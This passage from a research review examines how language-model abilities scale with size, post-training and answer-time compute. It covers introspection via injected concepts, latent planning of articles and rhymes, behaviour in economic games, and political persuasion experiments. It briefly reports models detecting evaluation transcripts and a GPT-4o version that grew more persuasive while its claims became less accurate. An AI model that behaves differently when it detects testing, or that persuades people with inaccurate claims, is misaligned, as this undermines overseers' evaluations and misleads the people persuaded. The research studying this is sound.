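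The highest scores come from commercial models whose sizes aren't public. Li and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and in every closed family the newer release scored higher than the older one. These figures aren't comparable with the open models' 0.714, because the transcripts differ and Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model. The improvement between releases could come from more compute, better post-training or more text about AI testing in the training data.

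### Reporting a change in the network

To test whether a model can report an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known state into the model. Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

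Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose a suitable layer and strength. They were the most capable models in the study and generally did best. But Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, and Lindsey found that post-training strongly affected performance. Some older models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals, which suggests that a tendency to refuse partly explains the standard versions' weaker results.

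In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) ran a sweep on open models and first showed that asking for a yes or no doesn't work in a small model. Adding a concept made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes", but it had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. The main text correctly interprets this as a general push towards "yes", although an appendix treats it as a sign of real sensitivity.

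Two other tests replaced the yes-or-no question, and a general push towards answering "yes" can't help the model with either. In the localisation test, a concept is added to the model's activations on one of several numbered sentences, and the model must give that sentence's number. In the comparison test, the same concept is added to two sentences at different strengths, and the model must choose the sentence where it was stronger.

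At the best layer and strength for each model, localisation improved greatly with size. Chance was 20%, and Llama's 1-billion-parameter model scored no better than that, while the 3-billion model scored about 65% and the 8-billion model about 88%. For Gemma 4, the trend was clearest on the comparison test with abstract concepts, where the three models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 4 billion parameters per token. The researchers note that scores did not rise with each increase in size on every test.

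The trend almost disappears in the average over all layers and strengths. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%, the Llama models averaged 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%. At their best settings, the 3-billion and 8-billion models both reached 100%. On the comparison test, the averages were 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Each pair of sentences appeared with the strengths both ways round, so a model that ignored the injection would score exactly 50%. The low scores suggest that at many settings the models tended to choose the weaker injection.

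Training changed how the model sizes ranked. After the researchers trained each model on localisation examples made from its own altered activations, the 1-billion-parameter model's average rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, while the 3-billion model reached 34.7% and the 8-billion model 28.3%. The smallest model's size therefore hadn't prevented it from doing the task. The researchers also report that this training carried over to the comparison test, but the 1-billion model's average there rose only to 52.2%, barely above chance.

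### The information comes before the answer

More pretraining can improve localisation even when model size stays the same. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a nine-sentence version of the test to checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. They compared the model's answers with those of a probe trained to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt.

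| Checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was almost fully available after a tiny fraction of pretraining, but the model learned to report it only later. The model had used about 650 times as much compute by the end of the main pretraining stage as at the 8.4-billion-token checkpoint. So this kind of reporting can improve with compute alone. The released model was also later pretrained on some other text, but it had no post-training.

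The results depend heavily on the set-up. Rubin and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which the released model answered best, which may exaggerate its gain over earlier checkpoints. When they altered a later layer at the same strength, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Comparing two model sizes at one fixed layer could therefore give very different results depending on the layer.

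The probe also succeeds before training, when the network's parameters are random and it has no self-knowledge. Altering one sentence therefore leaves a trace that a simple classifier can find. To localise the alteration, a trained model may only need to learn to detect that trace, which is much less than a general ability to examine its own processing.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open models, from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could not tell whether their computation had been changed. Ferrara asked the models about this in runs with a real change and in sham runs without one. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test ruled out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. A model trained for the task passed easily, so the method could have detected the ability.

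This doesn't contradict the localisation results. Ferrara's models had to judge whether anything had changed without a second sentence for comparison. Hahami and colleagues found this kind of question misleading in small models. In Ferrara's study, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so a sweep that recorded only answers would have missed that the model was less confident after a real change (AUROC 0.647).

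### Do these tests show introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a convincing test of introspection has to meet two conditions. First, the model must need access to its internal state to answer, so the input alone must not be enough. Second, the report must come from a representation of that state, not just from the state's direct effect on the output. For example, a simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would often be right, but it would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

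Singh and colleagues found that some published tests fail the first condition. In one, researchers sort sentences about everyday behaviour into two groups according to the model's own activations, show the model labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Models do this well, but a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well, so the task did not require access to the model's internal states. When Singh and colleagues used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, so a roughly ninefold increase in size made little difference.

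Injected concepts meet the first condition, because the text stays the same while the activations change. But Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions explaining the difference. The models may therefore be detecting something unusual without distinguishing a cause in the text from one in the network.

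The objection is strong against the claim that models inspect their own states, and Lindsey concedes part of it. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires an internal representation of the state, but the study offers only indirect evidence for one. The objection matters less if the goal is only accurate reports, since a reliable warning is useful even if it doesn't identify the cause.

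Larger Llama models might locate altered sentences more often because they are better at noticing anomalies, at following an unusual instruction or at linking a trace to a sentence number. A sweep across model sizes could separate these explanations by including trials with unusual text and unaltered activations at every size. If larger models were better at telling unusual text from altered activations, and not just at noticing that something was odd, that would be much better evidence that introspection improves with size.

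## Do planning and strategic play improve with size?

Within single families, larger language models are better at preparing for a word that comes later in a sentence, although the open models that researchers have examined most closely rarely prepare far ahead. Size also changes how models play games, but whether larger models play better depends on whether researchers judge play by its closeness to the theoretical solution, its closeness to human play, or its profit.

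### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen divide latent planning into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why both conditions matter. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But "is" would probably come next whatever the capital was, so representing "Austin" early didn't affect the word before it. In "an accountant", by contrast, the right article depends on the noun.

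### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested the chat versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and added the 32-billion model in tests that required only its answers. The comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well, since the five smaller models had the same pretraining and all learned from larger models in post-training.

The article test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 call for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. Models of every size wrote "a" correctly in more than 80% of cases. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters wrote it some of the time, and only those with 14 billion or more did so reliably.

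Another test used sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is" because the word after it will be "1". The 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance on the sentences that needed "is", while the 8-billion-parameter model and all larger ones got them all right. The small models could do the subtraction, since they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", no model wrote "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, perhaps because Qwen 3 is weaker in Spanish.

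### Switching features off and turning them up

A correct "a" or "an" doesn't show how the model chose it, so Hanna and Ameisen examined the model's internal activity using transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that imitate part of each layer but represent its activity with a much larger set of features, 163,840 per layer. Only a few features are active at a time, so researchers can often tell what each one represents. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description of someone who handles financial records activates features for "accountant", and these activate other features that favour "an".

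The researchers then changed these planning features and measured the probability of the right article. Setting the features to zero where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where it had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

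The boost also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, so these models already have a working connection between the planned noun and the article. Their problem seems to come earlier, since far fewer planning features are active when they wrongly write "a" than when they succeed. The 14-billion model has many active in both cases, and the smallest models seldom have any.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all the other features fixed, to test whether the representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly because the two representations are similar, which would involve no planning. The effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt about as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this is much less plausible for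 "is 1 dog left".

### Is there a jump at 14 billion parameters?

The evidence fits a gradual gain that crosses a threshold better than it fits a sudden new ability. Suppose a model's default preference for "a" over "an" has log-odds of 2, and the planned noun shifts the log-odds towards "an" by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in three models of increasing size. The log-odds of "an" are then −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, or probabilities of 18%, 38% and 62%. The shift grows by the same amount each time, but "an" becomes the more probable article only in the third model. Real examples vary in difficulty, which should make the measured curve smoother than this, and the share of correct "an" answers did rise smoothly through the middle sizes. The success of the fivefold boost also suggests that the shift is present in the mid-sized models but too weak.

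The cut-off also varies by task. It is 8 billion parameters for "is", 14 billion for "an", and beyond the tested range for "la". If a general planning ability appeared at one size, we would expect the same cut-off for all three. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases most common and most useful for predicting text.

Post-training can also affect planning. Qwen 3 base models were slightly better than the chat versions at the "an" task, but only the chat versions became good at the "is" task. The researchers suggest that the article task resembles pretraining text, while post-training emphasizes arithmetic more.

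Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a less strict criterion for planning and found it in much smaller models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They collected questions that suggest a particular noun, such as "eye" or "heart". As in the "thinks" experiment on false beliefs, they subtracted the average activations for one noun from those for the other, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token of a new question. In all 23 models, this changed both the noun in the answer and how often "a" or "an" came before it.

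Maar and colleagues conclude that planning starts at 1 billion parameters or below. This is compatible with the 14-billion result because they tested whether changing the plan shifts the article at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model gets the article right without help. Both studies found stronger effects in larger models, so the size at which planning emerges depends largely on how much planning a researcher requires.

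### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets can test planning over a longer distance. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed its representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, so the result doesn't show how large a model must be to do this.

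Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen 3, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Inside the larger models, the process looked more like a late search than a plan. The rhyme has little influence on how the model starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the position make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match.

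To test for forward planning, the researchers steered the models at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The 8-billion and 14-billion models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. If the models also planned backward, they should have changed the words before the rhyme to suit it. To test this, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and had the steered model fill it in, once after the line it had written under steering and once after its original line. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the words written under steering did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original words did.

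Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with another test. They removed the last word from a second line that a model had written, then asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first one. If the line leads up to its rhyme, the model should choose a word with the right sound more often than it would by chance. Every model did this, including those from Qwen 3.

The two methods differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them, so they may have changed only part of a plan. Maar and colleagues' test could overstate planning, because rhyme and meaning overlap. Words that rhyme with "light" include "night" and "bright", so a couplet about darkness might return to one of them because of its theme alone. Testing lines that share a theme but not a rhyme would distinguish the effect of rhyme from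 that of theme.

The evidence is better for planning over a few words. Some of Qwen 3's features favour a particular word, such as "night", before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen activated these features while the model continued unrelated children's stories. In one, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", with "in the" leading up to the new word. Larger models did this more often, but even at 14 billion parameters only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had adapted the preceding text to fit it.

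Ordinary pretraining may give models little reason to plan. After each prediction, the model receives the actual next word, so a model that failed to predict "an" can still predict "accountant" with "an" in front of it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model must continue from its own mistakes, could create more pressure to plan. If so, two models of the same size could differ greatly in planning because they were trained differently.

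### Readable content is not yet a plan

The broadest comparison across sizes uses a weaker definition of planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it began its answer. The probes did clearly better than chance at predicting properties of the answer, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps or the animal that would appear in a story.

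The researchers then compared ten chat models from four families: Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Qwen 2 (7 and 72 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 32 and 72 billion). Within each family, the probes worked better on larger models. Across families, size did not predict how well the probes worked. We would expect this if each family had its own starting level. However, two of the families have only two sizes, and probes have an advantage in larger models anyway.

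Hanna and Ameisen object that the model may not use the information Dong and colleagues extracted from it. For example, a request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for the date of an event. A probe that recognises the type of request can therefore predict the answer's length even if the model has not planned it.

They tested this with the animal stories. A probe on Llama 3 8B could usually tell which of four animals the model was about to mention, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the model's activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan there, the story should have switched to that other animal. In every model they tested, this happened in less than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change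 at all. The text before the animal rarely prepared for it either. For example, many other animals would have fitted just as well as the fox in "a small, curious fox".

This is strong evidence that a good probe score doesn't show that there is a plan at the position the probe reads. There could still be a plan spread over earlier tokens, which the replacement didn't change. Llama 3 8B, the only one of Dong and colleagues' models in this experiment, also responded to the replacement more than the other models did. But the experiment casts some doubt on the trend with size as well. In Qwen 3, the probes scored close to 0.6 at 8 and 32 billion parameters and below 0.5 at the other sizes, including 14 billion.

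### Two-thirds of the average

Strategic games require a player to anticipate other players as well as its own later moves. In the beauty contest, everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random should choose about 33, because the average would be about 50. A player who expects everyone else to reason that far should choose about 22, and one more step of the same reasoning gives about 15.

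Economists call the number of steps a player's level, k. If level 0 is a guess of 50, then

guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

With endless steps of reasoning, the guess falls to 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only their own guess. People don't usually reason that far. In the classic experiment, their first guesses averaged about 37.

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used Qwen 2.5 to separate the effect of size from that of other settings. The design combines six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five temperatures (which control how random the model's choices are), two levels of numerical precision, base and instruction-tuned versions, and three ways of describing the game, for a total of 360 combinations.

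Teo reports that larger models reason more deeply in the beauty contest, but this part of the evidence is weak. Guesses fall steadily with size at only three of the five temperatures, and only when the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter models are excluded. The four remaining models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect ordering by size would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is the paper's p-value (0.042). This p-value doesn't account for the decision to exclude two models.

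Among the exceptions, the 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 when its parameters were stored with 4 bits each, 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16 bits. Changing only the precision moved it from almost perfect equilibrium play to somewhere between levels 0 and 1. The 32-billion model, another exception, guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is 100 × (2/3)². It may have taken two steps of reasoning from a starting point of 100. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense, and if everyone knows that, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either. The level-k scale uses a different starting point and counts 44.44 as less than one step, so it may make the model look less sophisticated than it is.

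### Contributions that do not fall

Teo's other game tests cooperation. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32 tokens a round, but a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything earns 44. Contributing nothing is the equilibrium. People typically contribute about half at first and less as the game goes on.

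| Player | Average change per round (tokens) | Contribution in the last round (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 |
| People | −0.91 | about 3 |

The middle column averages over all the other settings, and the last column covers instruction-tuned models with a neutral description of the game. Average contributions did not fall the way people's do at any model size. The 32-billion-parameter model ended closest to people, but the smallest model was second closest.

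In a regression over all 360 combinations, size had no clear effect on the first contribution (standardised coefficient −0.010) and slightly lowered contributions in the second half of the game (−0.031). Instruction tuning had a considerably larger effect than size, raising both the first contribution (0.120) and the later ones (0.080). Numerical precision had no measurable effect on average.

Size had a clearer effect on how models respond to others. Teo told models what the other players would contribute and asked how much they would contribute themselves. At a temperature of 0.7, each extra token from the others raised the model's contribution by 0.18 tokens at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.27 at 7 billion and 0.57 at 32 billion. The difference between the smallest and largest models is more than three standard errors. For people who match others' contributions, the figure is between 0.5 and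 0.7.

Teo argues that contributions stay flat because the models retrieve a response that suits the type of game and keep to it, without revising their expectations from round to round. The best evidence is that, at all temperatures but one, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing the same amount when the prompt announced the final round, in which cooperation can no longer bring any future benefit. The model did react to the game's description, since it gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end.

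The flat line is weaker evidence because each model played with copies of itself. Suppose every player contributes 5 tokens plus 0.57 times the others' last average. A group that starts at 11.6 tokens will stay there, even though each player is responding to the others. If the 5 is replaced by 1, a group that starts at 10 tokens falls to 6.7, then 4.8, then 3.7. So flat contributions could come from a more generous rule rather than a failure to update. Grouping models with players whose contributions fall would help distinguish the two.

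### Levels of reasoning across families

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models from many developers on 13 games, with 30 plays of each. They estimated an average reasoning level, τ, for each model and game by treating its choices as if they came from a population in which the share of players at level k is

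f_k = τ^k e^(−τ) / k!

If τ is 1, for example, 37% of players are at level 0, 37% at level 1, 18% at level 2 and the rest higher. A separate parameter sets how strongly the payoffs in each game affect choices.

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all trained to reason at length, led in most games. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 8B, but it reached a higher level in only 5 of the 13 games, and its average level was slightly lower (0.81 against 0.91). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result in which the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3 did about equally well on a benchmark of social intelligence.

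Jia and colleagues' data show the opposite trend in another family, four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their average levels rise from 0.87 at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.03 at 7 billion, 1.40 at 14 billion and 1.65 at 32 billion. This may mean that size helps more once a model has learned to reason at length. But the increase from 14 to 32 billion depends on two games about coordinating with a player of unknown type. Without them, the 32-billion model averages 1.18, below the 14-billion model's 1.34.

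These estimates are also unstable. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B had estimated levels of 1.4, 0.003 and 3.4 in three versions of a competitive game with different stakes, but its depth of reasoning probably didn't change that much. The Llama comparison therefore supports the conclusion that size has no large, consistent effect on this measure more strongly than the conclusion that the larger model is actually worse.

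A similar level doesn't guarantee similar reasoning, either. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four open models all 144 games in a standard catalogue of two-player games with two options per player. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, a Llama 3.1 chat model and human players all had a fitted level of about 1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest level, 2.07, but it is the only mixture-of-experts model and the only one that reasons before answering, so the result isn't evidence about size.

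The two Qwen versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, and probes could detect in both which option the payoffs favoured. But the strength of this internal signal helped predict the choice beyond what the payoffs predicted only in the instruction-tuned version. When Ferraz and colleagues strengthened the signal directly, preferences shifted in both versions. In games with an obviously better option, the shift was about four times as large in the instruction-tuned version. A comparison of model sizes that recorded only choices could miss a change like this.

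### What counts as better play?

Jia and colleagues ask whether a higher level is always better, and in the beauty contest it isn't. If the other players are people whose guesses average 36.7, the winning number is about two-thirds of that, or 24.5. If three models of increasing size played at level 1, level 2 and the equilibrium, they would guess about 33, 22 and 0, so the middle model would come closest and the largest would be furthest off.

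| Guess | Distance from the equilibrium (0) | Distance from the human average (36.7) | Distance from the winning number (24.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| 22.2 | 22.2 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 36.7 | 24.5 |

Play improves with size by the first measure and gets worse by the second. By the third, it improves and then gets much worse. All three measures are based on the same guesses, so a researcher who reported only one could reach any of these conclusions, depending on which they chose.

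The same problem affects real comparisons. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. If the players know which round is last, each scores more by defecting in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first, so the equilibrium is to defect in every round.

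GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, is one of the best players by that standard, cooperating only 1.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, while people average about 37% in one-round versions. But playing close to equilibrium can earn less. Against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns 14 points in ten rounds, while constant cooperation earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32, and Gemini 3 Pro roughly followed this pattern.

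Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than size did. Several developers don't publish sizes, so the comparison is rough, but within a generation the larger version often cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were almost level. Cooperation sometimes changed more between generations than between sizes, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Larger versions therefore tend to be further from the equilibrium in this game, whereas larger Qwen models were slightly closer to it in Teo's game.

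Winning is easier to interpret in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play more than 40,000 matches across 50 betting games with hidden cards. The games were newly generated so that models could not rely on memorised solutions. GPT-6 Astra came first, winning 0.72 more chips per game than the average model, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. In 27 games with a known solution, the leading models earned as much as equilibrium play would, and the weaker models earned less.

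In the tournament, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 1.1 chips per game ahead of Flash-Lite, the smaller model of the same generation. Between families, a smaller model could finish ahead of a larger one. Gemma 4 31B finished 2.6 chips ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, an older model with more than twice as many parameters. The ranking predicted results in six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, even after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the models' general ability. So the models seem to differ in something more specific to strategic play, although nobody has yet measured how it changes across several sizes of one family. Counting wins and losses instead of chips gave a somewhat different ranking (the rank correlation between the two was 0.77).

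## How much comes from post-training and thinking time instead of size?

Post-training and extra computation at answer time can each improve a model's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training compute does. Researchers have measured all three effects on the same scale. There is less evidence on theory of mind, and the results are more mixed. Thinking before answering seems to help most when a story is designed to mislead, and reasoning models do worse than ordinary ones on some tests.

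### Written messages

Early evidence that larger models are more persuasive came from short written messages. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues. They then ran an experiment with 25,982 American adults, some of whom read one of the messages before giving their opinion. Persuasion rose by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). The result held when the researchers added a separate effect for each model family.

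They also scored whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Larger models did better on this score, and once the researchers adjusted for it, size no longer had a significant effect. The strongest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from size.

Size improves coherence, so adjusting for coherence removes part of the effect of size. The finding is therefore better read as an explanation of how size helped than as evidence that it had no effect. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The finding also applies only to single messages. In a conversation, a model also has to answer objections, which leaves more room for improvement.

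### The same training for every size

The same group, Hackenburg and colleagues, studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the policy again. A control group instead talked with a model about something non-political, such as dogs or office work. A model's effect is the difference between its group's final ratings and the control group's.

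The researchers trained ten open base models, seven from Qwen 1.5 and three from Llama 3, on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations with the same method. This is the most useful part of the design for separating size from post-training, because differences between these models can't come from one developer using better post-training than another.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect on opinion (points) |
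|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.24 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.68 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.07 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.44 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.89 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.35 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.95 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.70 |

These effects come from the first experiment, and most have a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6 points. Across the first two experiments, persuasion by the uniformly trained models rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The increase was only 0.32 points among models with their developers' own post-training (interval −1.18 to 1.85) and 1.59 points among all models together. All three slopes are the same in the July 2025 preprint and the manuscript that *Science* accepted.

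The slope of 0.32 is weak evidence that size stops mattering in commercial models, because its interval includes both zero and 1.83. Most of these models are closed, so their compute figures are estimates, and errors in such estimates flatten the slope. In a separate test, the interval for the difference between the two slopes excluded zero, but only narrowly (−2.72 to −0.11). It is safer to conclude that something other than size accounts for much of the variation among developers' models. For example, xAI's Grok-3 has about twelve times the estimated compute of GPT-4o, but the newer of two GPT-4o versions beat it by 2.7 points.

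### What uniform training leaves open

The slope of 1.83 combines two families. Fitting a separate line to each family in the table gives about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama. In the second experiment, which used different issues, the difference between Llama 8B and 405B is only 1.3 points per tenfold increase. The return to compute may therefore be smaller among larger models. The steepest part of the Qwen line is between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, where we expect basic coherence to matter most. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a curved line for the uniformly trained models, which fitted somewhat better than the straight one, but not by enough for them to prefer it.

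Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 32B took almost the same compute to train, yet the Qwen model was 2.1 points more persuasive. That is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The Qwen model has four times as many parameters and trained on about a quarter as much text, so persuasion may depend more on parameters than on the amount of training data. The difference could equally come from the content of the training text.

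The same training may also not suit every model equally well. A modest set of ordinary conversations might bring out most of a small model's ability but much less of a large one's, in which case the slope of 1.83 would be too low. There is some evidence that the uniform training left ability unused. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen 1.5 72B had an effect of 8.68 points, compared with 6.26 for the uniformly trained version of the same base model. At the uniform slope, gaining those 2.42 points would take roughly twenty times as much compute. But the study has both versions at only one size, so we can't tell whether the gap grows with model size.

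### Two versions of GPT-4o

The best-known comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues is between the GPT-4o versions of August 2024 and March 2025. In their third experiment, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, while the pooled slope predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. From this they conclude that post-training can easily outweigh size.

The 3.50-point difference is an average over conversations in which GPT-4o replied as usual and others in which a second model chose among its replies. For the usual replies alone, the difference was 3.15 points, which is slightly below the predicted 3.19 instead of above it. This hardly changes the conclusion, since a difference equivalent to a nearly hundredfold increase in compute would still be very large.

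The assumption of equal size matters more. The study estimates the same compute for both versions, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but OpenAI has not published a figure for either, and an appendix table lists GPT-4o at 1.5 × 10²⁶, about four times as much. An error shared by both versions would not affect the comparison, but extra pretraining for the newer one would. The two versions of Qwen 1.5 72B are better evidence on this point because their shared base model is public.

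The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Among the uniformly trained models, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. An increase in persuasion from post-training is therefore not equivalent to an equal increase from size.

Part of the explanation seems to be how many checkable claims a model makes. Instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence, which requires no training, raised persuasion by 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. That gain was larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

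### Choosing the best of twelve replies

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways to make Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Training it further on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had little effect (0.26 points on average). They also built a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. At each turn, Llama wrote 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score.

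This selection raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The August 2024 GPT-4o scored 8.55 in the same experiment. The 405-billion-parameter Llama, which took about 50 times as much compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter one, scored 7.64 without selection. Writing 12 replies with the small Llama takes about a quarter of the operations needed to write one reply of the same length with the large one.

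However, the small model had help from a much larger one. The reward model, which scored each of Llama's replies, was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues call the method post-training, but it could also reasonably count as answer-time computation, because it leaves Llama's parameters unchanged and uses extra computation while the participant waits.

Selection helped commercial models much less, by 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves a reward model little to choose from. If so, the benefit of extra computation at answer time depends on a model's post-training.

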